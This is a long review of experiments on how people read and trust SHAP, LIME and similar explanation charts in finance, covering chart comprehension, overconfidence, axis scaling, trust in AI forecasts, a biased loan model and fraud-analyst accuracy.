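In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how well people without special training read three of these charts. The charts explained a model that predicted Boston house prices from 12 inputs, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms. For the first experiment, they recruited 267 online participants with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant saw two of the three chart types, each for a different house.

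Participants answered nine questions about each chart. Two asked which inputs mattered most, four asked about the direction of effects, and three required adding contributions together. The paper's regression gives these estimates of how often a typical participant answered correctly:

| Type of question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs matter most | 87% | 88% | 77% |
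| Which inputs raise or lower the price | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| What several inputs add up to | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The force plot's ten-point deficit on the easiest questions is statistically clear, but the waterfall plot's lead on addition is not, even though showing the addition is the main reason to use a waterfall plot. In a separate analysis of all nine questions, participants scored about six percentage points lower with the force plot than with the bar chart. They also rated the force plot as less informative.

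Practice seems to matter. Participants did badly with the force plot when it was the first chart they saw, but the gap between it and the other charts mostly disappeared when they saw it second, after a bar chart or a waterfall plot. Among charts seen second, waterfall plots also led to slightly better answers than bar charts on the questions about direction and addition. A fraud analyst sees the same kind of chart hundreds of times, so tests on beginners may overstate how much the choice of chart matters at work.

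Collaris and colleagues tested whether two unusual design choices in SHAP's plots were causing the errors. Its waterfall plots run from bottom to top, and its force plots put increases on the left, where most charts put decreases. The researchers reversed both and repeated the experiment with 279 new participants. Neither change noticeably improved accuracy. There was weak evidence that the force plot's deficit was smaller this time.

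Across the two experiments, with 546 participants in total, the authors found no benefit from the more complicated charts. They tentatively recommend bar charts and advise against force plots. Their advice against force plots is less certain, because a force plot is a horizontal strip and so differs from the other two charts in layout as well as in how it represents the contributions.

When asked what would happen to the predicted price if a particular input increased, 91% of participants answered that it would rise or fall. The correct answer was that they could not tell, because a contribution compares the house as it is with the baseline and doesn't show what the model would predict for some other value. The authors suspect that people relied on common sense, for example that more crime must lower prices.

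A loan officer could easily make the same mistake. In the example above, the length of the loan adds 3 points, so the officer might naturally offer a shorter loan to reduce the risk. None of the four charts shows whether the model's prediction would fall with a shorter term, but a ceteris-paribus profile would.

This question was unusually hard, as was another about the smallest set of inputs that would take the price above a given figure. The two lower the averages for direction and addition, but the comparison between charts stayed much the same when the researchers left out both questions.

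The researchers had expected experienced people to benefit more from the complicated charts. They asked participants how familiar they were with graphs, how much they enjoyed thinking hard and how much they knew about AI. None of these traits substantially affected which chart worked best. In the combined data, people who reported knowing more about AI found the charts more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. Participants rated these traits themselves, so a test of numeracy might still separate good chart readers from poor ones.

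### Feeling that one understands the model

A reviewer who has seen dozens of explanations will form a general idea of how the model works. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, examined how sound such ideas are. They suspected an "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had described this illusion in 2002.

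In two studies, participants played lenders on a crowd-lending website, where individuals lend to one another. A random forest predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven inputs. A table showed 16 loan requests at a time, with each cell coloured by its SHAP contribution to the prediction. Participants could call up more requests, or invent a borrower and see the prediction. In one study, 40 people recruited through a university worked with a researcher on a video call. In the other, 107 people worked alone online.

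At each stage, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the inputs, and a 7 meant they also thought they knew the effect of particular values and how inputs interacted.

| Stage | Average rating, with a researcher | Average rating, alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
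| After exploring the coloured table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six described a borrower and asked for the model's prediction to within a band of about 20 percentage points, and two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Someone guessing would get 1.86 questions right on average. People who worked with a researcher averaged 2.85 and those online averaged 2.66, so both groups had learned something but still got most questions wrong.

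Online, 67% of participants lowered their rating when they saw their results, and the average fell below where it had been before they saw any explanations. People who worked with a researcher explored the table for an average of 9.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 for the online group. Their confidence dropped earlier, when they had to describe the model's behaviour. Writing a description made little difference to the online group's confidence.

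Six participants thought aloud as they worked, and they often built general rules from a few striking cells. One such rule, that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, left out the effect of other inputs, such as gender, in those cases. Some participants also assumed that an effect must keep going in one direction as an input such as the number of dependants rises, and called the model illogical when it didn't.

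The ratings are good evidence of overconfidence, but the study can't show whether the coloured table improved anyone's understanding, because no group took the test without having seen it. A disappointing score would probably lower most people's ratings in any case. The test also required people to predict the model's output, which loan officers rarely have to do because the prediction is already on their screen. That skill matters more for spotting unusual predictions, because an officer needs to know roughly what the model normally does to notice when it does something else.

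Self-ratings can be too high and still help show who reads a chart better. In the house-price experiments, people who found a chart more informative also tended to answer more questions correctly. A bank that relied on such ratings might identify which of its staff read the charts best but overestimate how well all of them read the charts.

Cunha found a similar mismatch between confidence and accuracy in a pilot study, though the samples were too small to be conclusive. Eleven people with a mathematical or statistical background classified cases with the help of SHAP charts. Those who saw waterfall plots were the most confident but got only 25% right, compared with 37.5% for beeswarm plots and 40.6% for bar charts. None of these differences was statistically significant.

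In a second study, 15 people tried to predict a loan model's decisions, first without explanations and then with charts that visualisation specialists had helped design. Their accuracy rose from 23.3% to 28.3%, again not a significant change. Guessing should score about 50% on approve-or-reject questions, so the choice of cases or the wording may have misled people. In the pilot, some participants were unsure whether to give the true answer or the one they expected from the model.

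### What people in finance prefer

Maathuis, Stalenhoef and colleagues (2026), in *Designing effective explainable AI*, asked people who already work with AI-supported decisions which displays they liked. Three were underwriters at a business lender, and three were consultants at an insurer. The consultants judged designs for detecting fraudulent car-insurance claims. Each group saw about 20 designs, which showed feature contributions, counterfactuals, comparisons with similar cases, or decision rules.

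The six end users compared every pair of designs within each type and rated each design on 11 criteria. They tended to like short sets of rules and plots that placed the current case among similar ones. They never chose between types, so the rankings cannot show whether an underwriter would prefer a list of rules or a bar chart.

The researchers then held a workshop with a compliance officer, a developer and two consultants who build explanation systems for financial firms. Each participant divided an imaginary $100 among the designs of each type. According to the paper, this group tended to prefer more complete displays, such as a full decision tree rather than a few rules, and preferred structured tables to plots for comparing similar cases.

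Workshop participants and end users disagreed most clearly about how to show similar cases. Workshop participants gave their favourite design an average of $47.50, but both groups of end users had ranked it last. The evidence that they disagreed about rules is weaker. The workshop's favourite received $32.50, while a design that did well with both groups of end users received $31.25. They disagreed little about feature contributions, where one design came first in the workshop and among the underwriters, and a close second among the insurance consultants.

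The study included only one compliance officer and one developer, and the paper pools their answers with those of the consultants, so it can't show how compliance officers and developers differ. It does suggest that a firm should not let the people who approve or build a display choose it for its users.

Maathuis and colleagues measured which designs people preferred, but not whether any design led to better decisions. Preference correlated more strongly with ratings of "easy to use" (about 0.5 at both firms) than with ratings of "trustworthy" (about 0.2). In 10 of 24 comparisons, a person's favourite was not the design they had rated highest overall.

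A display can be easy to use because it leaves out something the reviewer needs. Workshop participants noticed that the designs for feature contributions highlighted only the factors that increased risk, and they worried that reviewers would accept a negative result too readily. In the loan example, such a chart would show the 33 points against the applicant but omit the 13 in their favour.

### Axes, scales and units

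The workshop participants also complained that they could not tell what the scales meant or what the highest possible score was. In *Visual Representation and Financial Decision Making*, Jonaityte (2014) showed how much a scale can influence readers of ordinary company performance graphs. She recruited 200 people online, 83 of whom said they had investing experience. Each graph had five columns, one per year, with the exact figure printed on each and no vertical axis.

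In one task, participants saw graphs of two companies and chose the one that had performed better. They were wrong in 4.17% of judgements when both graphs used the same scale and in 10.83% when the scales differed, although the printed figures were still accurate. In another task, participants described the growth in a single company's profits, with the same figures plotted on a gentle, medium or steep slope. The share who said profits had "sharply increased" was 33.5% for the gentle slope, 37.0% for the medium slope and 66.5% for the steep slope.

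Investors did little better than participants overall, with 69.9% judging all eight pairs of graphs correctly, compared with 68.5%. Some pairs were accurate and others distorted, so these figures don't show how much the distortion affected investors. This group was also made up of online workers who called themselves investors, and professional analysts might do better. Among people who got full marks on a short test of financial knowledge, 81.4% judged every pair correctly. As with knowledge of AI in the house-price experiments, what people said about their own background was a poor guide to how well they read a chart.

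Jonaityte did not test explanation charts, but they are open to the same distortion. Charting software normally stretches the axis to fit the data shown. If one applicant's largest contribution is 18 points and the next applicant's is 2 points, the longest bar may be the same length in both charts. A loan officer working quickly could think the second applicant's debts are as serious as the first's. Printing the numbers beside the bars would help but might not prevent this mistake, since the participants in this experiment had the numbers too.

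Using one fixed scale for every applicant is safer, because a bar of a given length then always means the same number of points. However, most bars will be short, because the scale has to leave room for extreme cases. Coloured tables also need a fixed scale, or a shade that means 18 points on one screen could mean 2 points on the next. Waterfall plots need particular care because their axis often starts above zero. On an axis that runs from 19% to 23%, a rise in predicted risk from 20% to 22% takes up half the width of the chart.

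A fixed scale does not help if readers misunderstand the units. For many gradient-boosted classifiers, SHAP's software reports contributions in log-odds by default. Log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability. Contributions add up exactly in log-odds but not in percentage points. A contribution of +0.5 raises a 2% risk of default to 3.3%, and a 50% risk to 62%. The chart shows both contributions as bars of the same length, although the second increase is nearly ten times as large in percentage points.

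## What visual explanations do to stated trust

Many firms add explanations because they expect people to distrust a model that only gives an answer. Investors do appear wary of AI forecasts, although the effect on their own predictions is small. *Man vs. Machine* (Stradi and Verdickt, 2024) tested this in four experiments with 3,600 people in the United States who had invested in shares or funds. No participant saw an explanation of a model, so the results show the distrust that explanations are supposed to reduce.

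### Investors and AI forecasts

In the first experiment, 1,800 people predicted how much the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would return over the next year. They then read a forecast of 5% and predicted again. The researchers randomly attributed this forecast to Goldman Sachs analysts, to Goldman Sachs analysts using AI tools, or to an AI model alone. The five people whose predictions came closest to the actual return would each win €50.

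| Source of the forecast | Movement towards it, per point of difference | Credibility rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 0.52 | 4.39 |
| Analysts using AI | 0.47 | 4.26 |
| AI model alone | 0.50 | 4.14 |

The middle column shows how far people moved their predictions for every percentage point between the forecast and their own first prediction. They moved slightly less when the analysts had used AI. That difference is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance after accounting for people's financial knowledge and attitude to risk. The difference for the AI model alone is far from significant. A second measure, people's expected return divided by how risky they thought the index was, did show a weaker response to both kinds of AI forecast.

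The AI model got the lowest credibility rating, yet people moved their predictions almost as far towards its forecast as towards the analysts'. Someone who looked only at the ratings would have overestimated the effect of the AI label on those predictions.

Two further experiments, with 600 people each, confirmed that people find AI forecasts less credible than analysts' forecasts. In one, the researchers named ChatGPT as the source, and its forecast scored 0.36 points lower than the analysts' on the same scale. In the other, people learned the source only after making their second prediction, and the AI forecast scored 0.29 points lower.

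In the fourth experiment, another 600 people read a forecast from an AI model, and some also read a sentence naming its method. Those who weren't told the method moved their own estimates 0.38 points towards the forecast for each point of difference between the two. This rose to 0.57 when the sentence named ordinary least squares, the standard technique for fitting a straight line to data. Naming a deep neural network had no detectable effect.

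Some people instead read that the method satisfied the "Best Linear Unbiased Estimator properties", which made no detectable difference either. Ordinary least squares has these properties under certain standard assumptions, so the two descriptions could refer to the same calculation, but people followed it more readily under the more familiar name, ordinary least squares. Stradi and Verdickt suggest that people may prefer what they know or dislike what sounds complex, but they cannot tell which from their data. They also cite evidence that ordinary least squares predicts returns worse than deep learning, so people gave the most weight to what was probably the weakest method.

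A visual explanation could raise trust in the same way, by making a complicated model look simple. Stradi and Verdickt tested only one chart, a graph of company earnings, and it had little effect. In a later stage of the first experiment, they reminded 600 people of the 5% forecast. Some also read that earnings would rise by 5%, and others read this and saw the graph. On a five-point scale for how people's expectations had changed, the earnings forecast added 0.26 points, and the forecast with the graph added 0.36. With about 200 people in each group, the extra 0.10 could easily be due to chance.

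### Six charts of a biased loan model

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* examined trust in a model that people had good reason to distrust. Its experiments involved 818 people recruited online, about three quarters of whom had at most a beginner's knowledge of machine learning. The first 438 each saw one of six types of chart, and the rest took part in follow-up experiments.

The researchers trained a gradient-boosted model on census records to recommend or refuse loans based on age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. Women in the records had lower incomes on average, and the model learned to favour men. In a test set, it recommended loans for 24% of the men and 1.4% of the women.

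Every participant saw the same seven scenarios. Three showed a man, three showed a woman, and one showed a man and a woman who matched on everything except sex, but the model approved only one of them. Every chart type showed the same contributions in the same order of importance, so that differences in the answers would come from the display.

For each scenario, participants answered questions about what the model would decide, which input mattered most, and which inputs pushed towards approval or refusal. They also judged whether the model was discriminatory or unfair, and rated their trust in it. The trust questions covered the model's accuracy, its training data, and whether participants would let it decide on loans for themselves and others. The table gives the average total scores over the seven scenarios.

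| Chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 (a coloured table of contributions) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The two displays that people understood least, ceteris-paribus profiles and anchors, produced the most trust and the least perceived bias. The other four displays show each input's contribution directly. People understood them much better but trusted the model less, and they trusted it least with the force plot.

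The comprehension test somewhat favored the other charts over the profiles. Two of the three kinds of question were about the importance or direction of inputs, which the other charts show directly, while readers of the profiles have to infer how much an input matters from the shape of each curve. Someone who scored poorly on these questions might still have learned something useful from the profiles.

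Across individuals, people who understood more tended to trust the model less (correlation −0.28), but comprehension accounts for only about 8% of the variation in trust (0.28 squared). People also judged their own comprehension poorly, since the correlation between how well they thought they understood and how well they did was only 0.33.

### From comprehension to distrust

The researchers suspected that people who understood the charts better were more likely to notice the bias, and that noticing it lowered their trust. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a relationship runs through a third variable. It had three parts:

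- Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias.
- Each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust.
- Among people who perceived equal bias, each extra point of comprehension went with 0.05 more points of trust, an effect indistinguishable from zero.

Multiplying the first two gives the indirect effect, 0.27 × −2.35 = −0.63. Ten more points of comprehension would therefore go with about six fewer points of trust, almost entirely because of perceived bias. Comprehension does not seem to lower trust by itself, so there is no reason to expect the same result with a model without flaws.

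Mediation analysis cannot establish which variable came first. For instance, people who disliked the model for some other reason might have been quicker to call it unfair. The researchers therefore ran three more experiments, changing one factor at a time.

In the first, everyone saw ceteris-paribus profiles, but only one group could hover over them to see the exact size and direction of each input's effect. The second compared the biased model with a fairer one, using a new chart that combined features from the charts that were easiest to understand. The researchers had trained the fairer model to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at nearly equal rates. It was slightly less accurate than the biased model (79.0% versus 81.4%).

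The third experiment kept the biased model and changed only the display. One version of the new chart added ceteris-paribus profiles that appeared when users hovered over it, and the other had neither profiles nor axes. The table gives each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
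|---|---|---|---|
| Exact effects added to profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Fairer model instead of biased model | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Busier display instead of simpler one | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

All three results fit the researchers' account. Clearer information about the biased model made people see more bias and trust the model less, while a fairer model raised trust. With the busier display, people saw less bias and trusted the same model more, although they understood it about equally well.

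The effects are less certain than the paper's p-values imply. With about 76 people in each group, chance alone would produce a difference of 0.20 standard deviations or more about one time in five. But the paper reports p-values below 0.001 for trust in all three experiments, perhaps because its tests treated each person's repeated answers as separate observations. If each person had counted as one observation, the fairer model's effect on trust would probably still be significant, but the display's effect would not.

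The comparison of six charts is separate evidence that display alone affects trust. All six groups judged the same model in the same scenarios, but their average trust ranged from 45.8 to 58.3. A spread that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

### When lower trust is the right response

A loan officer who notices that a model treats otherwise identical men and women differently has good reason not to rely on it. The charts that made this easier to notice lowered trust, which in this case counts in their favour. A bank that tested the six charts and kept the one with the highest trust rating would have chosen the ceteris-paribus profiles, whose users perceived the least bias.

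In the fairness experiment, people using the new chart trusted the fairer model more than the biased one, so their trust responded to a real difference between the models. The first comparison could not show this, because a chart that made people suspicious of every model would also have lowered their trust in the bad one.

However, their judgement may have been less discerning than this suggests. Sex is a well-known source of discrimination, and simply seeing it on the chart could have made people wary. Some participants thought even the fairer model was discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age. A real lender would normally leave sex out of its model, but bias could still enter through inputs such as occupation or working hours, which can act as proxies for sex but look harmless on a chart. The experiments do not show whether people would notice this kind of bias.

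Trust also involves more than fairness. One of the questions asked whether the model was accurate, and someone could reasonably have called the biased model accurate but unfair. The total score merges the two judgements.

The model stayed the same in the display experiment, so there was no new reason to trust it. The version that raised trust added the profiles without hiding the model's use of sex. The extra detail may have drawn attention away from the bias, or the profiles may have made the model look more reasonable. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the two versions differed in their axes as well as in the profiles.

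A bank could thus raise its staff's trust ratings with a new screen while still refusing the same women. Staff would honestly report more trust, but their higher ratings would not be evidence that the model deserved it.

Trust seems to have depended much more on whether people liked the outcome than on the display. Participants trusted the model more when they expected it to give them a loan, or expected a refusal but thought it would be correct. The combined effect was 1.26 standard deviations, several times larger than the effect of any change to the charts. The researchers did not assign these expectations at random, so some people may have expected a loan because they already trusted the model. Loan officers, though not applicants themselves, could similarly trust a model more because its decisions tend to match their own.

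People's opinions about what helped them are also a poor guide to design. Fifty-two participants mentioned the baseline as the least helpful part of a chart, and 16 mentioned it as the most helpful, but removing it would make the chart easier to misread.

### Written explanations beside the chart

Adding a written explanation can also make a chart easier to understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, images of seven charts and some background on the model behind each one, and had it write explanations of them. The charts, which included SHAP and LIME displays, came from published work on subjects such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards.

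The researchers showed all seven charts twice to 128 people recruited online, once with the text and once without. About half saw the charts with text first. After each chart, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction.

| Rating | Chart alone | Chart with text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 |
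| Trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 |

The increases are modest but fairly consistent. A rise of 0.26 is equivalent to about one rating in four going up by a single step. The increase in understanding was statistically significant in all seven scenarios, and the increase in trust in six. An earlier study by the same researchers, with 63 people and text from the older GPT-4o, found increases of 0.43 and 0.30.

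In the credit risk scenario, the one closest to a loan officer's work, the text significantly raised participants' ratings of their understanding and trust. Across the versions with and without text, understanding averaged 3.88 and trust 3.93, close to the averages for the whole study.

The credit-risk chart was a variable importance plot, which ranks inputs by how much they matter to the model overall. It could show a reader that the model gives the most weight to repayment history, for example, but not why a particular applicant got their score or whether the model was right about them. The trust question, however, was about the model's prediction, so people who gave a higher rating after reading the text may have been expressing general confidence in the model.

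The text also mentioned accuracy improvements reported in the original studies, as the researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to do. For the circuit boards, it wrote that highlighted images had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a good reason to trust the system, but someone could accept it without understanding the image. The circuit-board scenario had the largest increase in understanding and one of the two largest in trust, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the statistic.

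### Feeling informed and being informed

In the loan experiments, people who understood the charts better trusted the model less. Truss and colleagues instead found that trust rose with understanding. In their mediation analysis, the rise in understanding accounted for 0.24 points of the 0.26-point rise in trust.

These results do not conflict. The loan model had a serious flaw for people to discover, while the seven scenarios were not built around one. The loan experiments also tested people's comprehension, whereas Truss and colleagues asked people to rate their own. Someone who feels better informed is likely to give higher ratings for both understanding and trust, even if they have learned nothing.

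Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have produced either real understanding or only an illusion of it, like the one Chromik and colleagues exposed by testing people on a lending model. Two other findings give some reason for caution. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text, even though there was much more to read, and that increase could have been due to chance. Those who found the text more helpful also did not show larger increases in understanding or trust.

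Inattention does not seem to explain the main result. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, but the increases were slightly larger among them. People with less experience of explanation tools also had larger increases. The researchers suggest that these people had more to learn, but may also have been overconfident.

Even real understanding would not show that the extra trust was deserved. The invented example below gives average trust ratings for a model that is right half the time.

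| Version | Trust when the model is right | Trust when the model is wrong | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart alone | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.75 |
| Chart with text A | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.00 |
| Chart with text B | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.00 |

Both texts raise average trust by 0.25 points, about as much as in the experiment. Text A raises trust only for correct predictions, which helps the reader distinguish them from incorrect ones. With text B, the reader can no longer tell them apart. Truss and colleagues did not compare trust in correct and incorrect predictions, so their result is compatible with either text.

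The participants made no decisions. A loan officer who trusts a prediction slightly more may still approve the same loans, because most cases are not close enough for a quarter-point rise in trust to change the decision. The officer might also stop checking cases that need a second look. Truss and colleagues recommend that users in high-stakes settings measure comprehension, error detection and reliance as well as trust.

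### A forecasting tool for finance professionals

Most participants in these experiments did not work in finance. Browne (2021) studied people who did, but on a very small scale, in *Explainable AI Techniques for ML-based Financial Forecasting*, a Leiden University master's thesis written during an internship at the consulting firm Deloitte.

Browne added three kinds of chart to PrecisionView, Deloitte's software for forecasting items such as revenue and costs. One showed how much each input contributed to a single forecast, another ranked the inputs by importance, and the third showed how the average forecast changed with the value of one input. Eight Deloitte consultants and seven clients tried the software in video calls.

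Each participant first used the version without explanations to find changes that would bring a forecast of administrative costs back to a planned €50,000. They then used the version with explanations for a similar task, aiming for a planned net revenue of €205,000. After each task, they rated their understanding of the software and their trust in it.

Average agreement with the statements about understanding rose by 1.45 points on a five-point scale, and trust also rose significantly. The quality of people's proposed changes improved only slightly, and Browne concluded that more research was needed to establish whether explanations produce better insights. Stradi and Verdickt's test of forecasts also found a clearer change in people's ratings than in their work.

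Browne found a rise in understanding about four times as large as Truss and colleagues did, but the two studies made different comparisons. Browne compared software without explanations to software with three kinds of explanation, while everyone in the study by Truss and colleagues had a chart from the start.

Several features of the design could also have inflated the ratings. Every participant used the version with explanations second, after some practice with the software and the task. They could easily guess which version was supposed to be better, and they gave their answers on a call with the person who had built it. One participant had initiated PrecisionView and led its development.

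Browne excluded two participants because they had not used the explanations, which left 13. One of the two had also proposed changes that missed the target by a wide margin. Excluding them makes sense for testing whether explanations help people who use them, but a finance department deciding whether to buy the software would want them included, because some of its own staff will ignore the charts too.

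The questionnaire was not an ideal measure of trust. Two of its four statements were that the software worked quickly and that its outputs were predictable, and a person could agree with both and still doubt the forecasts. The thesis gives only weak evidence about how much explanations affect trust, and it is useful mainly because its participants were professionals working on a realistic task.

### What finance leaders say they want

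Two industry surveys from 2026 seem to conflict on whether finance leaders would trade explanations for better performance. According to IT-Online, 71% of finance leaders would turn down an AI tool with 99% accuracy if it gave no reasons for its answers. This figure comes from a survey of more than 2,000 senior finance decision-makers, published in a white paper by the research firm IDC for Sage, which sells accounting software.

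EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* reports on the second survey. The research company FT Longitude surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software to banks, sponsored the survey. Sixty-three percent of the executives said they would consider less transparent AI if it performed better.

The same person could honestly give both answers, because someone who rejects a tool that gives no explanation might still consider one that gives a worse explanation. Saying they would "consider" a tool also commits executives to very little. The respondents differed too, since Sage surveyed finance leaders generally and the other survey covered only banks.

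The Sage survey's headline doesn't include the accuracy of the tool that people would use instead. If that tool explained its answers but was 95% accurate, the finance department would have five times as many errors to deal with. Some of the 71% might then change their minds, but others might still prefer it because an explanation can save them work. According to the same survey, finance professionals spend nearly 13 hours a week checking, reconstructing and defending AI outputs.

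The sponsors have a commercial interest in the results. The survey by Sage, a software company, also found that 71% of finance leaders would think better of a vendor that moved to "glass box" products, which show how they produce their outputs. This measures what appeals to customers, not whether it improves their decisions.

Survey respondents face no consequences for their answers. A real test would give finance teams two tools with known error rates, only one of which explained its answers, and record which one they used when mistakes cost them money. It would also need to record how many of each tool's mistakes the teams caught, because a team might prefer the tool with explanations and still miss more of its errors.

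## Whether visual explanations make fraud analysts more accurate

The most direct evidence comes from two linked experiments in which the same three professional fraud analysts reviewed real payments to an online retailer. The researchers knew which payments were fraudulent, so they could check every decision. Both experiments included a condition in which analysts saw the model's score without an explanation. The first experiment seemed to show that explanations help, but the second, which was closer to the analysts' normal work, showed no benefit.

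### The first experiment

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) used the retailer's fraud model, a random forest. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. The analysts approved or declined payments that the model was uncertain about.

In the first stage of the experiment, the analysts saw only the details of each payment, such as the shipping address and the customer's history. The second stage added the model's score, and the third added an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a case down each decision tree and credits every change in the prediction to the input tested at that point. All three methods' explanations were shown in the same format, as a list of the six inputs with the largest contributions, in red if they pointed towards fraud and green if they pointed away from it.

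| Condition | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Score only | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

Showing analysts the score made them faster but cut their accuracy by 11 points, and adding an explanation appeared to recover at least half of that loss. The drop was statistically significant at the 10% level, a lenient threshold that the researchers had chosen. The recovery was not significant for any of the three methods, although the paper on the second experiment describes it as if it were. By the published figures, chance alone would produce a lead as large as SHAP's about one time in 18, even before correcting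 for the number of comparisons the researchers made, so the evidence for a benefit is weak.

The researchers also chose a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent, compared with about 15% in the retailer's real queue. Analysts who expected a rate similar to the real queue's would have approved too many. Anyone who approved every payment would have been right 50% of the time, and the analysts who saw only the score did barely better than that.

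The three methods often gave different reasons for the same score. On average, SHAP and LIME shared 41% of the inputs they listed, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME's explanations used just 34 of the model's 111 inputs, and one of those inputs appeared in nearly 90% of them. The analysts were less inclined to agree that LIME's explanations had helped them decide faster. Yet their accuracy was about the same with all three methods, so it is unclear whether the content of an explanation mattered at all.

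### A more realistic repeat

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues ran another study with the same retailer, model and analysts. They released it in 2022 and published it at AAAI, an AI conference, in 2024. Both versions have the same table of results.

This time the sample kept the real fraud rate of 15%, and the number of payments rose to 500 in each condition. The analysts could also escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they would at work. The model's scores ran from 0 to 1,000. The retailer's system approved payments scoring below 500 and declined those scoring above 617, so the analysts mostly saw payments in between. No analyst saw a payment they had reviewed in the first experiment.

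The researchers also added two placebo explanations. One listed inputs picked at random from those available to the model. The other listed facts with no bearing on fraud, such as the last two digits of the internet address or whether the amount contained a 4, and coloured each red or green at random. If real explanations help because of the information in them, analysts should do better with them than with either placebo.

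| Condition | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Escalated | Seconds per decision | Percent Dollar Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Score only | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
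| LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| Random inputs | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Irrelevant facts | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

The score raised accuracy this time, after lowering it in the first experiment. Adding a SHAP explanation barely changed accuracy, which was 81.9% with the explanation and 82.2% with the score alone, but decisions took 16 seconds longer. No real explanation significantly changed accuracy, frauds caught or legitimate payments blocked compared with the score alone. When analysts saw random inputs instead of an explanation, they were 82.7% accurate and took 56.3 seconds per decision.

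Accuracy is a misleading measure here, though, because 85% of the payments were legitimate. Someone who approved every payment would have stopped no fraud but been 85% accurate, which is better than the analysts did in any condition.

### Percent Dollar Regret

The last column of the table is the researchers' own measure, Percent Dollar Regret (PDR), which weighs mistakes by what they cost the retailer. It is the revenue lost to wrong decisions, as a percentage of what the retailer would earn if every decision were right:

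PDR = Σ [ *B* × (β + δλ) + *M* × α ] × *v* / Σ [ *L* × (1 + λ) × *v* ]

Both sums run over all the payments, and *v* is the value of each one. *L* is 1 if the payment is legitimate, *B* is 1 if it is legitimate and the analyst blocks it, and *M* is 1 if it is fraudulent and the analyst approves it. Otherwise each of these is 0. The other symbols are weights:

- λ is the customer's future business, as a multiple of the current order. The researchers set it at 3, having found that customers returned 2.3 times a year on average.
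- β is the chance that blocking a legitimate order loses the sale. The data could not settle this, so they used 0.5.
- δ is the chance that blocking it loses the customer for good, which they put at 0.1 after talking to the analysts.
- α is the cost of a missed fraud, three times the value of the order. It covers the lost goods, the card processor's charges and the risk of attracting more fraud.

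A legitimate $100 order is therefore worth $400 to the retailer, $100 now and $300 later. Blocking it costs an expected $50 in lost sales and $30 in future business, while approving a $100 fraud costs $300. Suppose an analyst reviews ten legitimate $100 orders and one $100 fraud, wrongly blocks one of the legitimate orders and approves the fraud. The two mistakes cost $380 and the ten legitimate orders are worth $4,000, so PDR is 380 / 4,000, or 9.5%.

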